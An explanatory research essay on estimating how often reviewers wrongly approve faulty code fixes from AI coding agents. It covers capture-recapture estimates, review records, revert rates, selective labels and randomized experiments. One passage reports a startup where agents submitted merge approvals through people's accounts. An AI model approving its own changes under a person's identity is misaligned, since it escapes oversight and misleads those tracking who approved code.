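Suppose a project's later history, meaning its reverts, follow-up fixes and traced bugs, reveals 20 faulty fixes. Researchers then audit the same set of merged fixes without looking at that history, and find 30 faulty ones. Twelve are on both lists. The audit therefore found 12 of the 20 faults known from history, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the faults, then its 30 are 60% of the total, which must be 50. In general, with $n_1$ faults from the first check, $n_2$ from the second and $m$ from both, the estimated total is

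$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 30}{12} = 50.$$

The two lists contain 38 different faults, so about 12 more have escaped both checks. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the true total could plausibly be from 38 to about 61.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, so that a fault known from history is no easier or harder for the audit to find than any other. That is unlikely, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 100 faults, half of them obvious and half subtle:

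| Faults | True number | Found in history | Found by audit | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Subtle | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 50 | 25 |

The formula gives 35 × 50 / 25 = 70, which is 30 fewer than the actual 100 faults. Almost all the faults in the overlap are obvious ones, which makes the audit look more thorough than it is. The formula gives the correct answer of 50 for each row when the rows are calculated separately. Researchers can't sort faults that nobody has found, but they could make separate estimates for groups such as large and small fixes.

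The estimate is too high if each check tends to find what the other misses. For example, users mostly report crashes, while an audit might mainly measure speed. Suppose 50 faults are crashes and 50 are slowdowns. Users report 30 crashes and 5 slowdowns, the audit finds 5 crashes and 40 slowdowns, and 7 faults are on both lists. The formula gives 35 × 45 / 7 = 225, more than twice the true total of 100.

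False alarms also raise the estimate. If ten of the 30 faults in the first example were false alarms and none of them appeared in the project's history, the correct estimate would be 20 × 20 / 12, or about 33 instead of 50. Raw static-analysis warnings are therefore a poor choice for the second check. Researchers should also finish collecting the project's history before they report their findings to it, because repairs prompted by the audit would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

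The method also needs a large audit. Qi and colleagues found unmentioned changes in behaviour in 14 of their 30 fixes, and note that the project later repaired one of these, the java-util search. If that were the only faulty fix in the later history, the estimate would be 1 × 14 / 1 = 14, meaning that the audit had missed nothing. If the history also contained one faulty fix that the audit had missed, the estimate would double to 28 of the 30 fixes.

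## Were the changes that later failed reviewed by a person?

If a developer merged an agent's change without reading it, its later failure doesn't show how well people spot bad code. Counting later failures as overacceptance therefore requires knowing how many of the merged changes a person reviewed.

### How many agent PRs have a recorded review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked for review comments on the 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's curated subset, merged or not. They also compared agent and human PRs in the projects that had both.

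| Recorded review | All agent PRs | Agent PRs in shared projects | Human PRs in shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The 61.4% is the share of agent PRs that received no review at all, from either a person or an AI. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite it as the share without human review, but adding the PRs that only an AI reviewed brings the share without a recorded human review to 84%.

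Agent PRs were about as likely as human PRs to have a human reviewer in the same projects. The overall figure is low because a person took part in only about 10% of agent PRs in the other projects.

People who commented on a PR weren't always judging the code. In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agent PRs were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human PRs.

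Even among merged PRs, the share that went unreviewed differs between datasets. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, examined agent PRs opened in June and July 2025 and merged by the end of August. In a newer version of AIDev, 79% had no comment or review from anyone but the author. In a second dataset covering the same months, the figure was 49%. Codex accounts for 90% of the unreviewed merges in the first dataset, so much of the gap probably comes from which agents each dataset contains.

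These figures all describe the summer of 2025 or earlier. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined the full PR histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. The share of merged agent PRs without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the share for human PRs, about 14%. Most of the studies of reverts and follow-up fixes use AIDev data from the period when unreviewed merging was most common.

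Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in projects that sometimes merged without review, 25% of agents' bug fixes had no human review, compared with 41% of their refactorings and 69% of their test changes. For human PRs, the rates ranged from 8% to 14% across all types. Developers seem to have reviewed agents' fixes more often than agents' other work, so the figures for all agent PRs probably overstate how many fixes went unreviewed.

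Whether a review was independent depends on who counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues recorded which people appeared in each PR's discussion and averaged the results over projects:

| People in the discussion | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the PR's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "author" of an agent PR is usually the developer who gave the agent its task. If the agent counts as the real author, that developer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent PRs had independent review, compared with 48% of human PRs. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was checking their own work, and 25.4% of agent PRs had independent review.

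For measuring overacceptance, it is often better to count a developer who reads an agent's fix and merges it as a reviewer, even if no colleague looked at the fix, because the developer has accepted code they didn't write. But the developer also chose the task and wrote the instructions, and may share the agent's misunderstanding of the problem.

Reviews may also have become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects for AI research and development up to June 2026. The number of review comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for PRs without signs of AI and to 36% for AI-assisted PRs. About 80% of PRs without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted PRs and below 30% for developers who ran fleets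 of agents.

### Automatic merging

Some projects merge agent PRs automatically, without review. Branco, Canelas and colleagues (2026) studied such PRs from AIDev in *LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs*. Projects automatically merged agent PRs more often than human ones, and most often those from Codex and Claude Code. The automatically merged PRs were smaller and more focused, and maintainers were more cautious about PRs that deleted existing code.

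Projects tended to merge either all of their agent PRs automatically or none, and the more mature projects usually merged none this way. This makes the effect of review hard to measure, because reviewed PRs were generally larger and came from more mature projects than unreviewed ones. If unreviewed PRs had fewer reverts, the reason could be their smaller size.

### What GitHub doesn't record

GitHub's review records don't reliably show whether a person checked a patch. A developer might ask Codex to fix a bug, read and run the patch on their own computer, ask for two corrections, then open a PR and merge it a minute later. GitHub would show no review of that PR. It would show a human review if another developer clicked "Approve" on a patch without opening it.

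The first case may be common for Codex, whose users tend to revise its work in private before a PR exists. Duma and colleagues also count a PR without comments as unreviewed even if someone silently approved it, because their data don't distinguish the two. Conversations in a chat program or in person aren't recorded on GitHub.

PRs from outside contributors provide a rough check on how much review goes unrecorded. These contributors can't merge their own PRs, so someone with authority over the project normally has to decide to merge them. In Soualhi and Suleiman's data, 17% of merged human PRs and 36% of merged agent PRs from outside contributors had no recorded review, though somebody presumably looked at many of these, if only briefly.

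The gap between 17% and 36% suggests that maintainers examine agents' work less, and the gap remained after adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity. But the agent group may include PRs that maintainers requested, because Copilot and Devin open PRs from their own accounts, which could make them look like outsiders.

A recorded approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that 71 of 263 merges at one startup had only an approval that an agent submitted through a person's account. A person may have made some of those decisions and had the agent pass them on, but the records don't show which.

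### Do projects with less review rewrite more agent code?

Xia and Miller compared whole projects to see whether review was associated with how long agents' code lasted. For each of 177 projects, they estimated a hazard ratio for how soon people or agents modified agent-written lines compared with human-written lines. They then tested whether six project traits could explain why the ratio varied between projects, giving more weight to more precise estimates.

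Only the share of PRs merged without review had a statistically significant association with the hazard ratio between agent and human lines. The estimated ratio was 1.75 times as high in a project that reviewed no PRs as in one that reviewed all of them, or about 6% higher for each 10-point rise in the unreviewed share ($1.75^{0.1} \approx 1.06$). If agent and human lines lasted equally long in a project that reviewed every PR, the model would predict a ratio of 1.32 in one that merged half its PRs without review.

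The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so the increase per 10 points could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12%. The six traits together explain 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller chose the traits after exploring the data, which makes a borderline result more likely to be due to chance.

They see a consistent pattern of weaker safeguards going with more maintenance of agent code, and cite weak testing as another example. But they estimate a higher ratio for projects with a larger share of changes to test files (1.90, with an interval from 0.85 to 4.26), though this could easily be chance.

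Even a solid association wouldn't show that review catches faults. The outcome includes every modification, not only corrections, and Xia and Miller didn't test whether corrective changes to agent lines were more common in projects with less review. The unreviewed share covers all of a project's PRs, including those written by people, so the agent code that people later modified may have been reviewed. A team in a hurry might also skip reviews and build each agent PR on the last one, which would produce the same association without any more faults.

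### Why PRs that later needed a fix had both less and more review

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged agent PRs that had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days with those that didn't. Across all projects, the PRs that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time under review and had fewer review items. When one PR was drawn at random from each group, the probability that the later-fixed PR had fewer review items was 24 percentage points higher than the probability that it had more (Cliff's delta of −0.239). This looks like evidence that light review lets faults through.

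Comparing PRs within the same repository and adjusting for the number of files changed reversed the result for review items. A tenfold increase in review items was now associated with 2.4 times the odds of a later fix (p = 0.022). The model adds one to each count, so going from no review items to nine is a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase in commits was associated with 6.1 times the odds, and time under review was no longer clearly associated with later fixes.

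Review probably doesn't cause faults. A likelier explanation is that difficult changes attract more review and also contain more mistakes. In this invented project, thorough review halves the share of changes that later need a fix, whether they are easy or hard:

| Changes | Review | Merged | Later fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Light | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Easy | Thorough | 100 | 1 | 1% |
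| Hard | Light | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Hard | Thorough | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All | Light | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| All | Thorough | 400 | 31 | 7.8% |

Overall, thoroughly reviewed changes need a fix twice as often as lightly reviewed ones, because three quarters of the thoroughly reviewed changes are hard, compared with only a tenth of the lightly reviewed ones. A researcher who didn't know which changes were hard would conclude that review does harm.

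Light review looks worse if we add a second project that reviews all of its 1,000 changes lightly and later fixes 150 of them, perhaps because its code is fragile. Across both projects, 9.4% of lightly reviewed changes then need a fix (188 of 2,000), compared with 7.8% of thoroughly reviewed ones. Light review also looked worse in the real pooled data. The second project can't affect a comparison within projects because it has no thoroughly reviewed changes.

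The number of files is a poor measure of difficulty. A one-line change to code that handles simultaneous requests can be much harder than renaming a function in 30 files. The strong association with commits fits an explanation based on difficulty, since a difficult change often takes several attempts. So neither the pooled result nor the within-repository result shows how many faults reviewers caught or missed. The result for review items is also only moderately strong, since review items were one of four signals tested.

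### Approvals linked to later failures

A more direct approach would be to take fixes that a person explicitly approved and count how many later failed. Very little data of this kind exists, and no published study appears to provide it for agents' fixes in open-source projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest, but they counted review activity rather than approvals.

Companies have published somewhat more about approvals by AI. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge changes without a human reviewer. It combines fixed rules, a model that predicts a change's risk and, for most kinds of change, an AI reviewer that reads the code. The paper reports that RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes at Meta.

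RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI reviewer is better than people at spotting faults. The researchers say it is not a causal estimate. Some of the selection also depends on past reverts. One group of AI-written changes comes from standard sets of instructions, and a set qualifies only if it had a low revert rate over the previous 60 days.

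The revert rate is per reviewed change, but RADAR merged only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If the rest never merged, the revert rate per merged change would be about half the rate for other changes, not a third. Meta published no absolute rates, so it is unclear how many approved changes failed.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports the opposite result for developers who reviewed their own AI-generated changes. In spring 2026, a company introduced ARCTIC, a tool that helps developers do this by checking the code against its intended purpose. The revert rate for self-reviewed changes was 0.33%, compared with a usual rate of 0.17%. Without the number of reverts, we can't tell whether that difference is more than chance. The company had attributed no defects to these changes, so either the reverts had other causes or nobody had traced them.

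At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of PRs with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Revert rates stayed stable. This is mildly reassuring, but a real effect could be hard to see in the overall revert rate. If 1% of human-reviewed PRs and 2% of the others were reverted, the fall in human review would raise the overall rate only from 1.11% to 1.32%. He and colleagues also warn that developers may have used AI for safer changes.

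Better records of approvals would still leave some cases unclear. At Manji's startup, an engineer approved two agent-built PRs on the condition that a known problem was fixed first. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both PRs merged with the problem still there. The engineer later opened a PR to fix one of them. In a dataset, the engineer would appear to have missed a problem they had found before the merge.

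## What can revert and fix rates say about reviewers' mistakes?

A revert rate wouldn't measure reviewers' mistakes even if approval records were complete. A wrong change adds to the rate only if a reviewer approves it, its fault appears during the study period, someone notices the fault, and the repair is recorded as a revert or a fix. If any of these steps becomes more or less common, the rate changes, even if reviewers work exactly as before.

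### From a wrong submission to a recorded revert

As before, $w$ is the share of submissions that are wrong, $F$ is the false-acceptance rate, and $A$ is the share of right submissions that reviewers approve. Of the wrong changes that reviewers approve, let $s$ be the share whose fault shows within the follow-up window. Let $n$ be the share of those faults that someone notices, and $r$ the share of noticed faults that lead to a revert or fix researchers can find. Developers also undo some sound changes, so let $u$ be the share of approved sound changes that end up on record as reverted or fixed. The recorded rate is

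$$R = \frac{wF \cdot s\,n\,r + (1-w)A\,u}{wF + (1-w)A}.$$

The numerator adds up the recorded failures, and the denominator is everything reviewers approved. A project's history usually gives $R$ and the number of approvals, but none of the other quantities.

Here are two invented projects with the same recorded rate. To keep things simple, nobody reverts a sound change in either.

| | Project A | Project B |
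|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong submissions | 200 | 25 |
| Submissions approved | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong submissions approved | 50 | 25 |
| Faults that surface | 20 (40%) | 20 (80%) |
| Recorded rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Defect share | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| False-acceptance rate | 25% | 100% |

Project A's reviewers stopped 150 of the 200 wrong changes. Project B's reviewers stopped none, and the 200 changes they rejected were all sound. B's merged code still has half as many faults, because B received far fewer wrong changes. The projects have the same approval and revert rates, so someone with only those two numbers couldn't tell them apart.

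The 40% in project A could arise in many ways. Perhaps 40 of the 50 faults show within the window, someone notices 25 of those, and 20 lead to a revert or fix that researchers can find. Better crash reporting would raise both the number noticed and the recorded rate, even if review stayed the same.

An audit of Linux kernel commits gives some idea of how many faults surface. In April 2021, a senior kernel developer banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after researchers there had deliberately submitted faulty code. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then re-reviewed 435 commits associated with the university. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board judged that 349 were correct, 39 were incorrect and still needed fixing, and later commits had already fixed another 25. The remaining 22 no longer mattered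 or fell outside the review for other reasons.

If the 25 fixed commits were all faulty, kernel maintainers had accepted 64 faulty commits, and developers had repaired only 39% of them before the audit. The true share is probably lower, since the audit may have missed some faults. These commits came from one university and not from AI agents, so the figure is only a rough guide to repair rates elsewhere.

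The same episode shows how sound changes can end up in revert counts. The developer who imposed the ban had prepared reverts of the university's earlier commits. He dropped a revert whenever reviewers found the original commit valid, according to a kernel developer's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Without that check, a study of reverts would have counted those sound commits as failures. Even a few such cases matter when the rate is low. Eight reverts of sound changes in each invented project would raise its rate from 2.5% to 3.5%.

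Ignoring reverts of sound changes, the equation can be solved for the false-acceptance rate:

$$F = \frac{R\,a}{w\,q},$$

where $a$ is the share of submissions that reviewers approve and $q = s\,n\,r$ is the share of approved faults that surface. With a recorded rate of 2.5% and 80% approval, the top is 0.02. If 10% of submissions are wrong and half the faults surface, reviewers approve 40% of wrong changes. If only 5% of submissions are wrong, they approve 80%. Halving either unknown doubles the answer, so a small error in a guess about $w$ or $q$ can turn careful reviewers into careless ones.

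### What happened to the rejected changes?

Researchers could estimate $q$ by auditing merged code, as the Linux board did. Estimating $w$ is harder because it includes the wrong changes that reviewers stopped. Projects don't run rejected patches in production, so nobody learns how many would have failed.

Revert and fix rates are subject to what statisticians call the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant, the court eventually learns whether that person comes back for the hearing. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have come back. The recorded outcomes therefore come from people whom judges considered fairly safe, and they aren't a random sample of all defendants. Merged changes are selected in the same way, because reviewers approved them based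 on what they saw.

In each of the two invented projects, 20 faults surfaced in approved changes and reviewers rejected 200 changes. Without further information, the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong changes that reviewers approved, could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. It is lowest, at 20 in 220, if those 20 were the only wrong changes approved and all 200 rejected changes were wrong. It is 100% if all the rejected changes were sound.

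Statistical adjustment can narrow such a range only by adding assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers for cases where decision-makers know more than the records show. To get a single answer, it assumes that labels are missing at random once the recorded features are taken into account. For code review, this would mean that among changes with the same size, author and test results, reviewers are no more likely to approve a correct change than a wrong one. But a reviewer's job is to tell correct changes from wrong ones, so the assumption rules out the skill that researchers want to measure.

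Rejection alone doesn't show that a change was wrong. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent PRs of all kinds from projects with at least 500 stars. Only 126 (35.7%) had clear signs that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were duplicates, inactive, test submissions or similar. The other 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for rejection. In one case, maintainers of Microsoft's Aspire project closed a Copilot PR without merging it after a long discussion and many commits.

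The result is similar for bug fixes alone. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, or 46.41%. This count excludes fixes that were still open and all fixes by Codex. Including Codex would make the rejection rate much lower, because projects rejected only 14.8% of its decided fixes, based on the numbers Alam and colleagues report for the same dataset.

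Abujadallah and colleagues then looked at why fixes were rejected, using a random sample of 306. Only 17 (5.6%) were closed as incorrect, and 21 (6.9%) were closed because automatic builds or tests failed. Another 53 (17.3%) were closed for inactivity. In 23 more, the agent had broken down or become unreachable, and some of those pull requests contained no code. The researchers found no clear reason for the rejection of 151 fixes (49.3%).

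That last figure is far higher than in Alam and colleagues' sample, where 13 of 326 rejected fixes (4.0%) had no stated rationale. Including Codex may explain some of the difference, but part of it probably comes from how willing the researchers were to infer a reason from limited records. Abujadallah and colleagues' two raters initially disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases. Between about 14% and 63% of their rejected fixes could have been faulty, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were.

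These counts give a rough idea of what a fix rate implies. Peralta and colleagues' dataset has 6,179 merged and 3,620 rejected agent PRs, after removing those that only bots had commented on. If their sample is representative, at least 1,292 of the rejected PRs were faulty, or 2,492 if all the unexplained rejections were faulty too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified follow-up fix for 4.5% of merges in the same kind of projects. At that rate, 278 of the merged PRs in Peralta and colleagues' dataset would have one.

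| Share of faults that surface within 30 days | Wrong merges | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 278 | 10% to 18% |
| 39%, as in the Linux audit | 713 | 22% to 36% |
| 20% | 1,390 | 36% to 52% |

The same 4.5% could therefore come from projects that approve a tenth of wrong changes or from projects that approve half of them. Even these fractions reflect all of a project's checks, not only its reviewers, because failing tests caused many of the clear rejections before any reviewer needed to find the fault.

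Reviewers may also have caught mistakes in PRs that were later merged. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged PRs and found that in 28 the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback. In another 28, a reviewer had added commits before merging. GitHub records all 56 as successes, although the first version needed more work. Most of these changes concerned missing tests, build settings or project conventions rather than the main function of the code, but some may have removed real faults. Reviewers stepped in on 29 of Copilot's 49 merged PRs and on one of Codex's 167, so a count of rejected PRs will miss much of what Copilot's reviewers do.

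### Are reviewers too lenient with agents?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent merges had 1.62 times the odds of a verified follow-up fix compared with human merges in the same projects. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers go easier on agents than on people. For that to follow, each of these statements has to be true:

1. Merged agent changes get more follow-up fixes than merged human changes.
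2. They get more fixes because more of them are wrong.
3. More of them are wrong because reviewers let through a larger share of agents' wrong changes.

The difference in fixes is uncertain because the dataset probably lacks many repairs that people made to human merges. Even if the difference is real, the rest of the argument has problems.

A higher fix rate for agents' code implies more faults only if developers find and repair the same share of faults in agents' code as in people's. They might watch agents' code more closely, perhaps because they trust it less or expect to keep working with the agent on the same files. If 5% of merges in each group were faulty, the study's 30-day fix rates of 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people would mean that developers repaired 74% of agents' faults and 47% of people's. Nobody has measured whether the shares of faults repaired actually differ. The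 gap in fix rates was already there on the first day after merge, which could be due to closer monitoring or to agents' mistakes being more obvious.

Repairs may also take developers less effort, since agents made most of the verified fixes to their own merges. If an agent's change contains a confusing error message, a developer can ask the agent in one sentence to correct it. The same flaw in a colleague's code might not seem worth a new PR. Agents' code would then get more fixes for small faults, even if it had no more faults overall.

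This explanation is testable, because easy repair should matter much less for serious faults that someone would fix however much work it took. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues didn't grade the fixes by severity. Xia and Miller's hazard ratio for agent lines was lower for security fixes than for bug fixes, which is slight evidence for the explanation, but the intervals overlap so much that the two ratios could easily be equal.

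Suppose, though, that more of the merged agent changes really are wrong. Reviewers still may not be to blame, because agents may have submitted more wrong changes. The earlier formula for the defect share $D$ can be rewritten as

$$\frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{F}{A}.$$

The odds that a merged change is wrong equal the odds that a submitted change is wrong, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reviewers. If reviewers are equally strict with agents and people, the odds ratio between agents' and people's changes is the same after merging as at submission. For example, if 10% of human submissions and 15.3% of agent submissions were wrong, equally strict reviewers would produce an odds ratio of 1.62 among merged changes. If 20% of agent submissions were wrong, the odds ratio for submissions would be 2.25, and reviewers would have to be stricter with agents for the ratio among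 merged changes to be 1.62.

Some evidence suggests that agents submit more wrong changes than human developers do. Projects rejected almost half the decided fixes from four of the agents, and .NET maintainers rejected Copilot's PRs more than twice as often as PRs from Microsoft's own developers. But many rejections have nothing to do with faults, so these figures can't provide a value for $w$.

Task difficulty could bias the comparison in either direction. Hard tasks probably go wrong more often, so if developers give agents harder tasks than they do themselves, difficulty could explain the whole gap. But the .NET maintainers tended to give Copilot more bounded tasks. If that is typical, agents need more fixes even on easier work, and a fair comparison would show a larger gap.

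An experiment can avoid these problems by showing reviewers the same code with different labels. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) did this with 447 engineers at Microsoft in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether the commit message said that the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer.

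The AI label made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author. Its effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 on a standardized scale, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.061. But reviewers rated the same code as better, and its author as more competent (by 0.178), when the author was labeled a principal engineer.

So these engineers didn't go easier on code because it was labeled as AI-written. In earlier experiments that Butler and colleagues cite, reviewers were, if anything, harsher when AI was involved. In one, engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written. In another, at a Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, mainly because of reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves.

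This is decent evidence against a simple bias in favour of AI, but it doesn't rule out leniency in practice. Butler and colleagues' label described a person who had used AI, not an agent working alone. Some engineers may not have noticed the label, since only 28 of 238 feedback responses on AI-labelled code mentioned AI. They also rated and commented on the code without deciding whether to merge it. Most importantly, a developer who faces 30 agent PRs in a morning may approve wrong ones because there are too many to read, and a label on four short pieces of code wouldn't reveal that problem.

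### What the rates can still show

Revert and fix rates do have an advantage over experiments, because they reflect decisions by reviewers who have to live with the code they approve. Participants in an experiment don't, and this can affect how carefully they review. Some of Butler and colleagues' engineers left no comments even on code with deliberate bugs, so the researchers started requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

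Taking part in a study can also make people more careful. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues found that Google engineers spent about 10% longer on each review during an experiment than in the two weeks before it, whether they tried anonymous author review or reviewed as usual. Project histories don't have this problem, since reviewers usually don't know that anyone will later study their decisions.

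Revert and fix rates are also useful without any conclusion about reviewers. A maintainer estimating the repair work that will follow merging agents' changes needs the number of fixes, whoever was at fault. If someone has verified that the fixes corrected real faults, the share of changes with defects is at least as high as the fix rate.

Comparing revert and fix rates in the same project before and after a change in its review rules can also provide evidence about review, because it removes lasting differences between projects, such as how fragile the code is or how many users report bugs. Suppose a team merges 400 agent changes a month, and 2% of them need a fix. If it stops requiring a human reviewer and the rate rises to 4% over the next six months, fixes go from 48 to 96 per half-year. That rise is too large to be chance, and weaker review is an obvious possible cause.

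Other explanations are possible, though. If the team switched to a new agent in the same month, $w$ may have changed, and if it added crash reporting, $n$ may have changed. The evidence is stronger if the team changes one thing at a time and checks whether the rate moves soon afterwards. A company with many teams can do better by changing the rule for some of them first, ideally chosen at random, and using the others to estimate what would have happened without the change.

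### Random reviewers and hidden authors

Later failures would be much better evidence of reviewers' mistakes if reviewers were assigned at random. Normally, an expert may get the riskiest changes, so the changes they approve can have a high revert rate even if they rarely miss a fault. Random assignment would give every reviewer a similar mix of risky and safe changes.

In this example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned changes:

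| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Changes received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes approved | 900 | 700 |
| Approved changes that later fail | 45 | 14 |
| Failures per approved change | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Failures per change received | 4.5% | 1.4% |

For each reviewer, the last row equals $w \times F \times q$. Random assignment makes $w$ about the same for both. If $q$ is also similar, dividing Y's rate by X's cancels both terms, so Y's false-acceptance rate is about 1.4/4.5, or 31%, of X's. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many submissions were wrong. But the result is only relative, and it doesn't show how many good changes Y rejected. It also makes Y look better than Y is if the faults Y misses are mostly subtle ones that rarely surface.

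*The Selective Labels Problem* also uses differences between strict and lenient decision-makers. Its method, called contraction, starts with defendants whom a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. A prediction model picks some of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers then compare the remaining failures with that judge's. A company could test an AI reviewer the same way on changes that its most lenient human reviewers had approved.

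Some companies already assign reviewers at random for other reasons. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at Meta with about 12,500 authors. When an author had asked a whole team for a review, the system randomly assigned the change to one of the three most suitable reviewers. Meta wanted faster reviews, and the time that changes spent in review fell by 11.6%. Meta could also use these assignments to compare reviewers by how often the changes they reviewed later failed.

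Google assigns some reviewers at random as well. If an author isn't certified in a programming language, a certified engineer has to approve the change, and Google often picks that engineer from a queue of hundreds. But these "readability" reviewers mainly check style and good practice. Another reviewer may be responsible for whether the change works, so later failures would be weaker evidence of mistakes by the readability reviewers.

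Assigning reviewers at random isn't enough to show whether people treat agents' changes differently. Researchers would also need to hide the author, or at least whether the author is an agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tried hiding authors' names during real code reviews at Google. A browser extension removed the names for 300 engineers, who reviewed 5,217 changes, while a control group of 95 engineers reviewed 1,935 changes with the names visible.

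Even with names hidden, reviewers guessed the author correctly in 77% of normal reviews, mostly from the part of the code and the kind of change, but in only 5% of readability reviews. The odds that Google later rolled back a change didn't differ clearly between the anonymous reviews and the same engineers' reviews in the two weeks before or after. In the control group, the odds rose very slightly during the study. Hiding names therefore doesn't seem to have made review worse.

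A version for AI agents could show the label identifying a change as an agent's to a random half of reviewers and hide it from the rest. Both halves would receive the same mix of changes, so a difference in failures per change received couldn't come from worse submissions or harder tasks. The label would have to stay hidden after the merge, or developers might watch the known agent changes more closely. The agent's authorship could also be hard to hide, because a reviewer only has to guess between a person and an agent, and the style of the description may reveal which it is.

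Such a trial would have to be large, because failures are rare. If 1% of changes fail when the mark is hidden, researchers would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. That is more than Murphy-Hill and colleagues had, but a large company could collect that many quickly.

Experiments can also help interpret existing field data. Butler and colleagues cite a study of more than two million Google code reviews in which senior engineers had 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback than junior engineers. They compared this gap with the bias they had measured on identical code and estimated that reviewers' bias could explain about a third of it. The rest could come from better code or different tasks. They call the estimate illustrative because it compares ratings in an experiment with pushback in real reviews. A similar calculation for agents would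 need an experiment that measured approval of wrong changes.

### Auditing both approved and rejected changes

The most direct way to estimate the false-acceptance rate is to check random samples of both approved and rejected changes. In project A, auditors might check 100 of the 800 approved changes and find 6 wrong, then check 100 of the 200 rejected ones and find 75 wrong. Scaled up to all 1,000 changes, that makes 198 wrong changes, of which reviewers approved 48 and rejected 150. The estimated false-acceptance rate is 48 out of 198, or 24%, close to the true 25%.

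But six faults are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the fault rate among the approved changes alone runs from 2.2% to 12.6%, which puts the false-acceptance rate anywhere from about 11% to 40%. Auditors should therefore spend most of their effort on the approved changes, where faults are rarer. They also shouldn't know which changes were approved, since they might assume that an approved change is fine. If a reviewer had a change corrected before merging it, the auditors should check the original version too, so that the reviewer gets credit for catching the fault.

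The Linux audit covered only commits already accepted into the kernel, so it couldn't provide a false-acceptance rate. Even this took considerable work, as a commenter on LWN noted that the board's report thanks 85 developers for re-reviewing the code. The closest example for agents is Qi and colleagues' rerun of merged and rejected performance fixes, though the two groups weren't comparable.

Researchers can avoid auditing by submitting changes they already know to be wrong, which in principle measures the false-acceptance rate directly. The University of Minnesota's faulty patches were based on this idea, but the researchers hadn't asked the kernel's reviewers for consent. One of the academics who had complained about the study wrote on LWN that research on people needs their consent, and that even wasting their time counts as harm. The paper was withdrawn.

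A company could run such a test openly, as many do when they send staff fake phishing emails. Reviewers would agree in advance that some changes might contain planted faults, and someone else would block those changes from reaching users. Knowing about the test would probably make reviewers more careful, so the result would understate how many faults they normally miss. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than agents' accidental ones.

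Researchers can also learn from ordinary records if they link each review to what happened later. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) did this for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It used a statistical model to find which factors distinguished reviews in which someone identified a security flaw from those in which reviewers missed one.

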